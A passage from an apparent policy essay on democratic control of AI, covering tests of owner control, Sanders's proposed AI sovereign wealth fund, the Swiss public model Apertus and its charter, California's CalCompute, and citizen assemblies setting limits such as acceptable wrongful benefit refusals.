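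This ranking casts some doubt on the assumption that state ownership puts the public in charge, but the government in the third tier is mainly a regulator. A state-owned company could belong in any of the tiers, depending on whether it surveys its users or gives an assembly a binding vote. *The urban right to AI* (Mushkani, 2026), a later thesis, stresses that the ladder describes how power is distributed, including the authority to contest, revise and decommission a system, rather than who attends.

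Critics reply that citizen bodies may lack expertise, fragment governance or entrench local prejudice. For fields such as healthcare and aviation, Mushkani and colleagues propose that communities set values and objectives while specialists guide the technical parameters. That division is hardest to draw in cases like the benefits case, where a confidence threshold looks like a technical parameter but determines who gets paid without delay and who has to appeal.

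### Six tests

The accounts differ on who should decide, but together they suggest six tests. Each test applies to a single link in a chain of delegation, because a minister may control an agency even if citizens do not control it through her.

| Test | Evidence that would count as a pass |
|---|---|
| Mandate: who sets it, and who can change it? | A public text specific enough for an outsider to show that the institution has failed, and a case in which the owner changed the text and the institution's conduct followed |
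| Information: does the owner have any that the agent did not supply? | Findings that someone else collected, on cases that someone else chose, and a decision that changed because of them |
| Refusal: has the owner ever used a refusal or veto? | A recorded refusal of something the agent wanted, which held |
| Recovery: could the owner take the task back, by when and at what cost? | A plan with dates, costs and available staff, and a rehearsal that worked |
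| Challenge: can affected people win? | Reversals that reach most of the people the institution treated wrongly, soon enough to help them |
| Removal: can anyone remove those in charge? | A past removal for poor performance, or a legal power that someone outside the institution could realistically use |

The mandate test combines Dahl's criterion of control of the agenda with Tucker's requirement of a clear objective. The benefits act fails it because nobody can show that an agency has broken a rule allowing automation "where appropriate". Tucker cites the US communications regulator's duty to serve "the public convenience, interest, or necessity" as another vague objective. When legislators leave the objective vague, someone else decides it. Tucker's example is American antitrust law, where judges made a major policy change without elected representatives by switching from one school of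 economic thought to another.

A vague mandate also makes the removal test harder to interpret. Tucker observed in 2018 that the US securities regulator had to protect investors, keep markets fair and help companies raise capital, and that its new chair planned to shift the emphasis to raising capital. If a statute doesn't rank a regulator's goals, whoever appoints its head can change policy without changing the law. The removal power then gives control to the president or minister who holds it, but not necessarily to the legislature or the public.

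Another test is whom the owner can remove. If a minister loses her job over a scandal about refusals but the managers, the supplier and the threshold all stay, voters have removed somebody without gaining control of the decision. The evidence of control is stronger if decisions changed after people were replaced.

The information test draws on enlightened understanding, assessability and tracing. Tucker's example of failure is bank supervision. Supervisors insisted that they could not publish the state of individual banks, so nobody outside could oversee their work until a bank failed, which Tucker calls a "trust us" regime. In the benefits case, the minister could pass the test by having outside caseworkers re-decide a random sample of refused claims, including claims from people who never appealed.

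That sample would also help with the challenge test, because appeal statistics alone can mislead. Suppose the caseworkers find that 100 of 1,000 refusals were wrong. Only 12 of the 1,000 people appealed, and 10 won, all of whom had been wrongly refused. The managers can truthfully report that 83% of appeals succeed, even though 90 of the 100 wrongly refused people got nothing. A low success rate is also ambiguous, since it may mean that the original decisions were good or that the appeals office agrees with whatever the system decided.

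### When a pass or a failure misleads

It takes a long record to tell whether an owner never uses her veto because she agrees with her adviser or because she cannot refuse. In the earlier example of an excellent adviser with a congruence of 0.9, the owner overrules the adviser on about 1.1% of decisions. Over 20 independent decisions, there is an 80% chance that she will overrule nothing. An owner who cannot refuse will also overrule nothing, so 20 decisions without a veto are weak evidence of which kind of owner she is. Over 200 decisions, the chance falls to about 11%, so a record with no vetoes is fairly strong evidence that she is not using her veto when she has reason to, or that her adviser agrees with her more than she thought.

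A veto may be working even if it has gone unused for a long time, because managers who expect a refusal may drop a proposal before it reaches the board. Drafts that managers withdrew or rewrote after hearing the owner's view would be evidence of this. Not every intervention should count as passing the test, however. A board that rejects a new logo but approves every staffing plan has given little evidence that it is in control, and a minister who overturns refusals only for claimants in marginal constituencies is using her power badly.

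The recovery test needs numbers, because an owner can take back almost any task given enough time and money. Suppose an agency receives 5,000 claims a week and a trained caseworker can decide 25. Taking the work back would require 200 caseworkers. If hiring and training them takes six months, about 130,000 claims will pile up before they start, unless the system keeps running in the meantime. An agency that has kept 20 caseworkers deciding a tenth of its claims by hand is better prepared, because they can train the others and it has a current record of how long the work takes. However, it has to pay their salaries every year, even though it may never need to take the work back.

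An owner should want more capacity to take a task back when errors would do more harm and be harder to reverse. Not every task is worth that expense, and nobody expects a tax office to keep staff who could do all its arithmetic on paper. The owner should also know whether she could return the task to people or only move it to another AI model. If she can switch suppliers, she no longer depends on one company, but she still depends on AI if nobody on her staff can decide a claim.

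The tests can also mislead because an owner sometimes gives up control on purpose. Tucker's best argument for independence is that it makes a commitment credible. Politicians who need to be popular now may abandon a goal that the public wants them to keep, which is partly why central banks have mandates for price stability. Such a body should do badly on the tests of refusal and removal, because nobody would believe the commitment if ministers could overrule its decisions or dismiss its members at will.

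Such a surrender differs from drift because the legislature makes it openly, for a widely supported purpose, and can still end it. An independent body must therefore do well on mandate and information, even if it fails the other tests by design, and the legislature must keep a realistic way to repeal the arrangement. This is also why adding up the six scores would be a mistake. The benefits agency would do better than an independent body on removal, since the minister can dismiss whoever she likes. But it does poorly on mandate, because no legislature decided that managers should choose how many wrongful refusals to accept, and on information, because the minister learns about the refusals only from those managers.

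## What current proposals for public stakes in AI companies provide

The *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, which Bernie Sanders introduced in the U.S. Senate on 18 June 2026, is the most detailed proposal for public ownership of AI. It would give the public a 50% stake in every large American AI company and put the shares under a new Independent Commission for Democratic AI. The bill's text shows which decisions Sanders wants the public to make and through whom, but not how anyone would use those powers.

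Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) judged Senator Bernie Sanders's bill, S. 4825, unlikely to pass while Republicans control Congress. In December 2026, The New Republic's *Bernie Sanders Declares AI to Be a “National Emergency”* still described it only as introduced. The bill lapses when the current Congress ends in January 2027, and Sanders would then have to reintroduce it. According to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*, he plans to revive a different bill in the new Congress, one that would ban AI more capable than people at most things.

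### How the public would get its half

The bill imposes a tax that companies pay in newly issued shares. *An End to AI Competition?*, a critical analysis from the American Action Forum, a free-market think tank, points out that a company with 100 shares must therefore create 100 new ones to transfer half the company, rather than hand over 50 existing ones. This halves every existing holder's portion. The bill overrides any company rule that limits new shares or requires shareholders to approve them.

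The public would get half of each class of shares, so founders could not keep control by holding a class with extra votes. This could also limit the trust set up to protect Anthropic's mission, which holds a special class of stock that elects some of the company's directors. If the commission held half of that class, the trust would need the commission's agreement to choose those directors.

Whenever a company later issued shares to staff or investors, it would have to give the fund an equal number. If it sold a tenth of itself to a new investor, the existing private holders' portion would shrink by a fifth instead of a tenth, because the fund would keep its half. The tax would also apply to any new company that grew large enough. These two rules partly address Beren Millidge's point that newcomers erode a one-off stake, but they would make it harder for AI companies to raise money.

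A company counts as large enough if its AI business takes in more than $200 million a year. AI business includes data centres, chips and other computing equipment, advanced robotics, and models trained with at least 10²⁵ operations. A company with other lines of business, such as Google, would have 90 days to split off its AI business.

The public's stake could exceed half, which would give the commission an outright majority. If a company bought back 10 of its 100 privately held shares, the fund would own 100 of the remaining 190, or 52.6%. A company that underpaid the tax would owe 60% of its equity instead of 50%.

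### What half the votes can do

With exactly half the votes, the commission could block an ordinary resolution, but it could pass one alone only if some other shareholders didn't vote. In companies with many small shareholders, some never vote. In Delaware, where most large American companies are incorporated, an ordinary resolution normally needs a majority of the shares represented at the meeting. If the commission held 100 of 200 votes and private holders cast only 90 of theirs, the commission could pass the resolution alone. It could not approve a merger or a change to the company's charter alone, because these normally need a majority of all shares, which would be 101 votes.

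In his op-ed announcing the plan, Sanders promised the government "equal representation on each company's board". The bill instead directs the commission to elect as many directors as its shares allow. Under Delaware's default rule, the candidates with the most votes win the board seats, so the commission could fill every seat if turnout among private holders were 90%. With full turnout, the two sides would tie. A company's own rules might produce an even split, but the bill does not require one.

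Managers, not shareholders, make most of the decisions that worry people about AI, such as when to release a model or whether to start a large training run. They sometimes ask the board for approval, and half the directors can then defeat the proposal. But if managers already have authority to release models, stopping a release takes a board majority.

The bill also forbids the commission from voting in ways that coordinate how rival companies compete. In his office's press release, *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, Sanders said that Americans must be able to slow AI down. The commission could slow one company, but that company would lose customers to its rivals, and slowing all of them together may be the coordination that the bill forbids. American Action Forum doubts that anyone could enforce the ban, because the fund's directors at every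 company would be pursuing the same goals. If that is right, the commission would have more power over the industry than the bill appears to give it. A ban that works may prevent the commission from slowing AI down, which is what Sanders most wants it to do.

### The bill and the six tests

Some of the six tests for control require a track record, such as a refusal that held. A bill can't have a track record, so it can only give an owner the legal powers needed to pass the tests.

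| Test | What the bill provides | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Mandate | Five goals in a statute that Congress can amend | A ranking of the goals, or a measure of success |
| Information | Directors on company boards, and published votes | A right for the commission to inspect models or safety tests |
| Refusal | Half the shareholder votes, and board seats | A rule that companies must seek approval before releasing a model |
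| Recovery | Nothing | Any plan or staff for doing without a company's systems |
| Challenge | Nothing new | A way for people harmed by a company's AI to get a decision changed |
| Removal | The President may dismiss commissioners for inefficiency, neglect or malfeasance | A way to dismiss them for bad judgement during a five-year term |

The five goals are worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency. The fund's directors may pursue them even against the company's financial interests, and nobody may challenge a director or a board decision on the ground that it advanced those goals. The bill would therefore protect a director who cited solvency in voting to replace 10,000 employees with AI, and also one who cited worker welfare in voting against it.

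Directors ordinarily have a legal duty to serve the company and its shareholders, so this immunity would make the fund's directors much freer than others to vote for safety even when that reduces profit. But it also weakens shareholder lawsuits as a check on directors, without giving workers or users a similar right to sue.

The commission's directors would see the same board papers as other directors. The bill does not settle whether they could share what they learned with the commission's staff. The commission could hire as many people as it needed at the fund's expense, but the bill caps staff pay at a federal rate of a little over $180,000 a year, far below what AI companies pay experienced researchers. Only one of the seven commissioners is required to have worked on developing, deploying or governing AI. Anyone who worked for a covered company in the previous two years is ineligible,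 and former commissioners may not work for one for five years. These rules protect the commission's loyalty but limit its expertise, an example of the competence–control dilemma.

The bill does not restrict the commission's own use of AI. A small staff would have good reason to use an AI system to summarise the board papers of dozens of companies, and the best systems would probably come from the companies the commission was supervising.

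The commission must publish its shareholder votes every quarter. It must also report each year on the boardroom activity of "each commissioner serving on the board" of an AI company, but another clause bars anyone on such a board from being a commissioner. If the text is read literally, the annual report would have nothing to cover. Sanders presumably meant the fund's directors, whose work the public would most need to know about.

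The President nominates all seven commissioners and the Senate confirms them. The nominees must come from lists that the Senate majority leader draws up for four seats and the Speaker of the House for three. Both leaders normally belong to the majority party in their chamber, although Sanders's office describes the lists as "bipartisan names". The leaders must consult a senior opposition member on five of the lists, but they need not consult anyone on the lists for chair and vice-chair. At most four commissioners may belong to one party, though the other three could be independents whom the same leaders chose. The bill sets no deadline for the lists, so a leader who disliked the commission could keep seats empty by withholding a list.

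### How much money, and where it would come from

Sanders's office values the fund at $7 trillion. The bill authorises Congress to spend 5% of the fund's average market value each year, less running costs. At that valuation, Congress could spend about $350 billion a year, or just over $1,000 per American. His office describes this as a guarantee, but Congress would have to approve the spending and decide how to divide it between payments to individuals and services such as health care.

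People's Policy Project puts the public's half at "over $1 trillion", compared with the $7 trillion estimate, mostly because the two count different companies. People's Policy Project counts only OpenAI, Anthropic and a company split off from Google to hold its Gemini models. Half of OpenAI is worth $426 billion at its March 2026 valuation of $852 billion, and half of Anthropic is worth about $483 billion at the $965 billion AP reported. A $7 trillion fund implies companies worth $14 trillion, so that estimate almost certainly includes chipmakers and data centre owners, which the bill's definition covers. If Nvidia is worth $5 trillion, half of it would be worth about $2.5 trillion. With only the three model developers, the 5% payout would be closer to $50 billion a year, or about $150 per person.

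Sanders told reporters that the money would come from company dividends, though he acknowledged that many AI companies are not profitable. Private shareholders would receive the same dividend per share as the fund, so companies would have to pay out $700 billion in total for the public to receive $350 billion. OpenAI spent $2.22 for every dollar it earned in the first quarter of 2026, according to Asianet Newsable's *Trump Administration Reportedly In Talks For U.S. Government Stake In OpenAI*.

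If dividends did not cover the payouts, the other source of money would be selling shares. Roll Call reported that the fund could not sell any, but the text provides only that no payout shall *require* a sale, which seems to leave the commission free to choose one. A commission that sold 5% of its holding every year would lose its automatic block on ordinary resolutions with the first sale, and would own about 30% of each company after ten years. Until AI companies pay large dividends, the public may have to choose between receiving payouts and keeping its voting power.

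### Smaller stakes and other kinds of owner

OpenAI proposed a "public wealth fund" in April 2026 that would give every citizen a stake in AI-driven growth. According to Asianet Newsable, relaying CNBC, the fund would hold diversified long-term investments, and OpenAI would donate some of the first shares. The Financial Times later reported talks with the Trump administration about a more specific version. Each leading American AI company would put 5% of its shares into a fund like Alaska's, which invests the state's oil wealth (Ziady, 2026, *OpenAI in talks to give Trump administration a 5% stake*). According to The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly offers the Trump administration a five percent stake*, the talks were still "conceptual" and the plan might need an act of Congress.

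A 5% stake in OpenAI would be worth about $42.6 billion. If the fund paid out 5% of that each year, each American would get roughly $6 a year. A 5% holder cannot block anything alone, and the reports mention no board seats. Sanders told AP that people who favour 5% may be hoping to "buy off the public", and that his own plan was "very different".

The Decoder raises another concern, that a government with a stake in OpenAI would be more likely to rescue it. Sanders's bill bans using the fund's money for bailouts, but Congress could still pay for one from general taxation.

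The US government already owns part of a company in the AI supply chain, but it agreed not to use most of the power that came with its shares. In August 2025 it took a 10% stake, worth $8.9 billion, in the chipmaker Intel. Intel announced at the time that the government would have no board seat or special right to information, and would vote with Intel's board on most matters.

Abdul El-Sayed, whom Bridge Michigan reported as the winner of Michigan's US Senate race in November 2026, supports Sanders's half-ownership proposal but adds that the public should appoint or elect a bare majority of directors at every frontier AI company (Abdul for Senate, *First, Do No Harm*, 2026). This would avoid tied boards and give the public a board majority even where it owned no shares. The plan does not specify who would appoint these directors, who could vote for them or how anyone could remove them, so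 it is hard to tell whether they would answer to citizens or to whichever politicians chose them.

El-Sayed's plan also lists things AI may never do, including denying medical care and making hiring or firing decisions. These bans would apply to organisations that use AI, which Sanders's bill does not cover. In the benefits example, owning half of the software supplier would not change the agency's 95% threshold, but extending El-Sayed's list to disability benefits would override it.

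Other supporters of social ownership want to keep politicians from controlling the shares. An essay in Jacobin proposes purpose trusts, which hold property for a stated aim instead of for named people. Different trusts could pursue different aims, so no single government would decide what AI is for. However, trustees are agents too, and a purpose trust has no shareholders or voters to complain if they neglect its aim. Someone outside the trust needs the power to sue or replace them, and whoever has that power becomes the principal in practice.

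### Would a government that profits from AI regulate it less?

Nathan Sanders and Bruce Schneier, writing in Schneier on Security, share the senator's aims but think public stakes would work against them. A government that profits from AI companies has reason to loosen regulation, tolerate the mistreatment of workers and suppress competition. They suspect that AI executives are open to the idea because they expect favourable policy worth more than the shares they give up. As evidence, they say Norway's oil-funded wealth fund and American public pension funds have done little to change the companies they own. They would rather tax AI companies and have public institutions build competing models.

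This incentive is fairly easy to measure under Sanders's bill. The annual payout depends on the fund's market value, so a safety rule that cut AI share prices by a tenth would reduce the payout by $35 billion, or about $100 per person. Voters would notice the smaller payment sooner than a disaster the rule had prevented. Leddy's *Sanders calls for tax on ‘systemically important AI activity,’ payable in equity* quotes a related objection from Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. DeHaven notes that the government buys from AI companies, investigates them and can prosecute them, and he thinks it cannot stay neutral in those roles if it also owns them.

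Other critics expect a government shareholder to interfere too much. American Action Forum warns that private directors, fearing retaliation, might vote as the administration wanted, and that suppliers would compete for "the best relationship with the White House". The economist Dean Baker asked why any progressive would want to give Trump more power over companies.

Matt Bruenig of People's Policy Project replies that the critics contradict one another, since some expect the state to care only about returns and others expect it to ignore returns and meddle. He thinks how the state behaves depends on the goals of the officials in charge. He answers Baker that Trump already pressures companies in which the government owns nothing, such as the broadcaster CBS, and has done little with the government's stakes in 29 companies, worth about $27 billion.

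The two fears are compatible, though, because the same administration could relax a safety rule to protect share prices and also press a company to dismiss a critic. Sanders's bill addresses personal conflicts of interest by forbidding commissioners to own AI shares, but Congress would still both write the rules for AI companies and spend the payout. Trump's restraint with existing stakes is weak evidence of how an administration would use a much larger one, because a holding like the one in Intel gives it far less power to misuse than half the votes and a share of the board at every major AI company. If, as Bruenig argues, everything depends on the goals of officials, then public ownership increases both the good and the harm they can do.

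### What the government did without owning a share

Bruenig argues that private ownership does not protect a company from the state, and says as evidence that Trump shut down Anthropic's Fable model "with the flick of a pen". The government's order did have that effect, but the order itself was narrower. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), on 12 June the government used export controls to bar all foreign nationals, including those employed by Anthropic, from using Fable 5 and the related Mythos 5. Anthropic then switched both models off for every customer to make sure it complied. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, called the order the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

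The government lifted the controls on 30 June. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reported that Anthropic had restored access to Fable worldwide. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick attached conditions to lifting the controls and that Anthropic accepted them. DW, the German broadcaster, reported that the government also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners.

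The case supports Bruenig's reply to Baker but weakens his claim that ownership gives the government faster control than regulation does. Officials stopped a leading model the same day without owning shares or needing a new statute, while a half-owner would have had to persuade the company's board.

It is harder to judge whether the officials were right. Anthropic said that it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow way around Fable's safeguards, and that other public models could find the same software flaws. Anthropic is an interested party, but it also said that the government's letter gave no details of the security concern, so outsiders cannot tell whether officials had found a serious danger or misread a minor one. The government had helped test Fable's safeguards before the launch, but a seat on Anthropic's board might have given it a fuller picture, if the director could understand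 the results and was free to share them.

Ownership would matter more for harms that no emergency power covers. Export controls let the government stop foreigners from using a model, but they don't let it stop a company from selling software that replaces American office workers. The commission's directors could vote against such a product. With only half the seats, though, they could block it only if managers needed the board's approval to sell it.

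## How publicly built AI models are governed

A government can build an AI model that competes with private ones instead of buying stakes in AI companies. Supporters call this a public option. If private products become too expensive or too bad, people can switch to the public one, so companies have to match it to keep their customers. The Public AI Network (2024), a coalition that campaigns for the idea, argues that large AI models tend towards natural monopoly because few firms can afford the computing power, data and specialists. It thinks a public option would set "a dependable price and quality floor".

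The coalition's white paper lists three features of public AI. Everyone can use it free or at cost, the public has ultimate control over its development, and its funding keeps firms from privatizing it later. *Public AI White Paper* (Sieker, Tarkowski and colleagues, 2025) treats publicness as a matter of degree. Its scale, described in Open Future's *White Paper on Public AI*, rates a project by attributes such as openness, by its functions and by who controls it. A project can score well on openness but badly on control if anyone may download the model while a few engineers decide how it behaves.

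reframe[Tech]'s *Public AI*, a summary of the same white paper, divides AI into three layers: computing power, data and models. A public body may own one layer and depend on private firms for the others. The white paper's goal is at least one fully open-source model about as capable as the leading private systems, with public computing capacity to train and run such models.

### Who decided what in Apertus

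Apertus, a Swiss model, is unusually well documented. The federal universities ETH Zurich and EPFL built it with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS) and released it in September 2025. *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) describes two versions, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The team trained both on 15 trillion tokens, or fragments of words, in 1,811 languages. It published the parameters, the code, and scripts for rebuilding the training data, so outsiders can check most of its choices.

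The model is small by the standards of private labs. By a common rule of thumb, six operations per parameter per token, training the larger version took about 6 × 10²⁴ operations. Sanders's bill covers models from 10²⁵ operations upwards, and the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) uses the term "frontier model" only for those above 10²⁶.

The engineers chose the training data, but website owners could keep their sites out of it by using a file called robots.txt to tell AI crawlers to stay away. The team applied the opt-outs in force in January 2025 even to pages that crawlers had collected years earlier. People who wrote on those websites, such as longtime forum members, could not opt out themselves and depended on the owner to do so.

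The team wrote a Swiss AI Charter of eleven articles for moral and political topics, drawing on constitutional values such as neutrality, federalism and consensus-building. It then asked 163 Swiss residents how far chatbots should follow each article. Among those with an opinion, agreement ranged from 92.6% to 99.4%. But few people oppose principles such as clear answers or courtesy, and respondents could not propose a different article in the main question. This counts as consultation on Arnstein's ladder. In describing the survey, Hernández-Cano and colleagues mention no article that the team rewrote because of it, though they say the initiative plans to open the charter to wider revision.

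To train Apertus to follow the charter, the team gave the text to Qwen3-32B, an AI model made by the Chinese company Alibaba, and had it rate possible answers to controversial questions from 1 to 9. Training then made Apertus more likely to give answers like those that scored well. Swiss residents had endorsed the charter's principles, but a private company's model was used to apply them to each answer. For uncontroversial questions, the scores came from a model that other developers had built on Meta's Llama.

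Those judgements are also hard to check. The team numbered the charter's clauses so that the judge could tie its ratings to them, but instructed it to give only a score without an explanation, so nobody can look up which clause an answer broke. The team tested the judge on answers that Qwen itself had made progressively worse, so the test could easily miss faults that Qwen doesn't recognise.

Outsiders know all this because the team published it, and anyone with enough computing power could repeat the training with a different judge and compare the results. Few private models allow that. But the openness isn't perfect. AIAL's *Apertus v1.5* (2026), an outside review of the current version's training-data summary, gave the summary 87 out of 100 for transparency but gave its general information section only 48 for clarity.

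### Who pays for Apertus and who can change it

Public institutions supply the researchers and the computing power. The Swiss AI Initiative, which runs the project, allocated 8.5 million hours of processor time to many large research projects in one funding round, according to the EPFL page that carries Petersen's *Apertus becomes the foundation model of Current AI's new chatbot*. At an illustrative two dollars an hour, that time would be worth $17 million. Private firms are still essential. The supercomputer uses Nvidia chips, the training code builds on Nvidia software, and companies host the model for most people who don't want to run it themselves.

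The initiative has a steering committee, and EPFL's *Apertus* says that engineers and researchers from the three institutions update the model. CSCS (2026) announced version 1.5 on 24 July 2026. Blick's *Apertus 2.0* reported that the team was already training a successor for 2027, the largest model its own infrastructure can handle.

Nobody can withdraw Apertus from people who have downloaded it. A foreign government therefore couldn't cut them off the way the American export order cut off Anthropic's customers in June 2026. Blick cites that episode in explaining why Switzerland builds its own model. But the Swiss team also couldn't recall a version that turned out to be dangerous.

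Users can influence the model mainly by showing the team where it fails. Netzwoche's *Schweizer KI Apertus und Protons KI-Assistent Lumo spannen zusammen* (2026) reported that the Swiss software company Proton would pass voluntary feedback from users of its AI assistant to the researchers. Users can choose to share their anonymised chats. This helps the team find bad answers, but the team can't learn from a chat log whether the user would have wanted a different charter.

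### California's unbuilt computing cluster

In 2025, the California Legislature passed an act setting up a consortium to design CalCompute, a publicly owned computing cluster that would preferably be within the University of California. The act leaves decisions about training data and model behaviour to the cluster's users.

The consortium would have 14 unpaid members. One official, the state's Secretary of Government Operations, would appoint eight of them, a majority. Four of the eight would come from universities and laboratories, and four would be technology experts. The Speaker of the Assembly would appoint three representatives of organised labour, and a Senate committee would appoint three members from groups such as ethicists and consumer advocates. The consortium would recommend how to govern and fund CalCompute and how to decide who may use it, describe any proposed deals with companies,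 and then disband.

This part of the act takes effect only when the legislature funds it. In May 2026 California Compute, a coalition campaigning for the cluster, said that the legislature had not done so and that the state could not form the consortium until it did. In August, State of California's *Report Section 11546.8 of the Government Code*, an entry in the register of reports that agencies must submit to the legislature, still showed no report ahead of the 1 January 2027 deadline. Elected politicians clearly control CalCompute in that they can refuse to fund it, but their control over a working cluster would depend on rules that nobody had yet written.

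### Can a weak public model discipline private firms?

Suppose a translation office would pay ten francs a month more for a private model than for a public one because the private model is better. The private firm can then charge up to ten francs more than the public price before the office switches. This limit is tighter when the gap in quality is smaller, so a public model can restrain prices for one task and have no effect on another.

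The strongest case for using Apertus is in translation, where it competes with private services. Swissinfo's *One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* reported in September 2026 that the canton of Ticino had decided to move the automated translation of its administrative documents to Apertus. The canton's migration office, which handles personal documents in several languages, benefits most. Artificialy, a local AI company, told Swissinfo that it often prefers Apertus to other models for its clients' translations.

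The gap is large for harder tasks. Early users called Apertus "unusable", and a firm that works with it estimated that version 1.0 was about two years behind the best American models at launch. Version 1.5 is better, but Imanol Schlag, who co-leads the project, says in EPFL's *Apertus 1.5* (2026) that it "is not about competing with frontier models from private companies". That is a reasonable aim for a university project, but it falls short of the white paper's goal of a public model comparable to the leading private ones. Apertus therefore puts little competitive pressure on companies selling AI that writes complex software.

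A public option can succeed even with few users, because customers have no reason to leave private firms if those firms respond by cutting prices. Apertus has passed four million downloads, and its community lead knows of at least 70 outside deployments, but Swissinfo notes that downloads need not mean real use. Neither figure shows whether any private firm changed its prices or terms. Finding that out would require comparing the firms' contracts and price lists from before and after a customer gained a usable alternative.

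A better objection is that private companies already give away models. Before fine-tuning, the larger Apertus model averaged 67.5% on six tests of general language understanding, compared with 67.3% for Meta's Llama 3.1 and 69.8% for Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 at similar sizes. An office that wants to escape a private supplier's prices could use Llama or Qwen. Apertus adds price pressure only where it is better than those models, or if Meta and Alibaba stop releasing models, which it is partly insurance against.

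Apertus may influence standards more than prices. The Public AI Network expects public developers to work out responsible practices that governments could then require of everyone. Apertus came close to comparable open models even though its developers honoured website owners' opt-outs, which makes it harder for a company to argue that it can't do the same. This argument doesn't depend on anyone using Apertus, but it does depend on the result holding at a larger scale. Apertus can't establish that, because it was trained with less than a tenth of the computing power that California's definition of a frontier model requires.

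If California builds CalCompute, researchers who lack computing power could use it to test the models that companies sell, and so give the public information that the companies did not supply. It would not provide consumers with a rival chatbot.

### Giving citizens the decision

The Apertus team wrote its charter first and consulted residents afterwards. Some reformers would reverse the order. One Project's *How to Make AI Serve the Public* proposes a Global AI Assembly, in which people chosen by lot would hear from experts, deliberate and set binding goals and limits for AI. A technical body would turn these into enforceable standards. Local assemblies would decide matters such as whether a town gets a data centre.

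People chosen by lot have no donors or elections to worry about, so they should be harder to lobby than politicians. One Project cites polling in which 66% of Americans supported citizen panels that help set rules for AI. But the assembly would rely on governments to enforce its decisions, through control of advanced chips, regulation and public shareholdings. One Project admits that OpenAI's 2023 experiments with democratic input never became binding. It calls the recommendations of France's citizens' climate convention binding, but President Emmanuel Macron rejected three of the 149, and the government weakened others.

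The assembly's technical body would also be an agent, with more expertise than its principal, the assembly, and probably a longer term. One Project makes the body answerable to the assemblies but does not explain how assembly members who have gone back to their jobs would check its work or dismiss its staff.

In *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) look more closely at where such a body would make choices. They go through the development of a model and match each decision with a type of voting problem from social choice theory, the mathematical study of how to combine people's preferences into one decision.

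| Decision | What people would express | How to combine it |
|---|---|---|
| Whether to allow a use | Conditions the system must meet | Vote for a set of measures, then take the median for each limit |
| Training data | The mix of data types they want, and types to exclude | Divide the dataset in proportion to preferences |
| Labels | Which label fits each example | Choose the most popular label, or keep the spread of opinion |
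| Design of the model | Minimum requirements, such as energy use | Vote among workable designs, or let groups veto some |
| Rules of behaviour | Principles they approve of | Elect a set of principles |
| Sources used after release | The mix of sources they want | Divide in proportion, with vetoes |

The voting method can determine whether a minority's principles get into a charter. Suppose a charter has room for three principles. Six of ten people approve of A, B and C, and the other four approve of D, E and F. If the three most popular principles win, the charter includes none that the minority approves of. A proportional method can halve the weight of a person's vote once the charter contains a principle she approves of. A then wins the first place with six votes, D beats B for the second by four to three, and B takes the third.

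Bachmann and colleagues also propose ways to test a finished system. One is to run it with and without a group's stated preferences and count how often stating them left the group worse off. Testing only for equal treatment is not enough, because a system that ignores everyone's preferences would pass.

### Setting a limit on wrongful refusals

The benefits case shows how one of these decisions could work. Before the agency uses its system, five groups each state the most wrongful refusals they would accept per 1,000 refusals. The numbers below are invented.

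| Group | Highest acceptable number |
|---|---|
| Claimants' association | 5 |
| Disability charities | 10 |
| Caseworkers' union | 20 |
| Taxpayers' association | 40 |
| Finance ministry | 100 |

The median is 20 and the average is 35. If the finance ministry exaggerates and asks for 500, the average rises to 115 but the median stays at 20. The ministry could change the median only by naming a figure below 20, which would lower it when the ministry wants it higher. This is why Bachmann and colleagues suggest using medians to set limits. Managers could still choose the confidence score above which the system refuses a claim, as long as wrongful refusals stayed within the limit. The public would decide how many mistakes to accept without having to understand confidence scores.

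Whoever decides who gets a seat still has a lot of power. If two more claimants' groups join and each names 5, the median falls from 20 to 10. Bachmann and colleagues recommend that people also decide democratically who should count as a stakeholder and how much weight each should have, but they do not settle either question themselves.

The choice of measure could matter even more. In the earlier example, 100 of 1,000 refusals were wrong, but only 10 people won an appeal. The system would fail a limit of 20 if the agency counted every wrong refusal, but it would meet even a limit of 10 if the agency counted only successful appeals. Under One Project's plan, the technical body might well choose the measure, since doing so looks like implementation. Citizens would therefore have to choose both the measure and the limit, and have someone outside the agency collect the figures. Bachmann and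 colleagues know of no established method for choosing measures and limits together, and they have not tried their framework on a real system.

### Controlling the model and controlling its use

Even a charter that citizens wrote would not control everyone who used the model. Current AI runs a chatbot on Apertus, but Petersen notes that EPFL does not operate the chatbot or manage its users' data. Public AI's *With 1.5x the love, from Switzerland* (2026) describes a separate service that offers the same model, and One Project describes that service as a consumer cooperative. The Swiss team recommends instructions for the model that include a summary of its charter, but each operator can replace them with its own. Developers have also produced more than a hundred modified versions of the model.

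Article 10 of the charter requires that "ultimate control and decision-making authority always remain with humans". A benefits agency could download Apertus, use it to score claims, and send out every refusal scored above 95% without anyone reading it. The model might still answer questions about human control well while the agency's other software turned its scores into refusals. The legislature would have to change the benefits act to stop this.

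A public model could still make the agency easier to supervise. The agency could keep one version for as long as it liked and give an auditor an identical copy. Without asking a supplier for permission, the auditor could then test the system on old claims to see whether it tracks the relevant facts. The minister would have to order such an audit and act on the results. Likewise, the canton of Ticino has to decide whether an official must check the original document before relying on an Apertus translation in a residence case.

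## How governments control the companies they own

Governments were directing expert managers long before AI, and state-owned enterprises provide the longest record of how well governments did it. Researchers have mostly studied whether these companies make money, and much less often whether they do what their owner wants.

### The instruments

A government usually starts with an ownership policy, a public document that explains why it owns companies and what it expects from them. The OECD's survey *Ownership and Governance of State-Owned Enterprises 2024* (2024) found that 26 of 49 jurisdictions had such a policy, and only nine said they reviewed it regularly.

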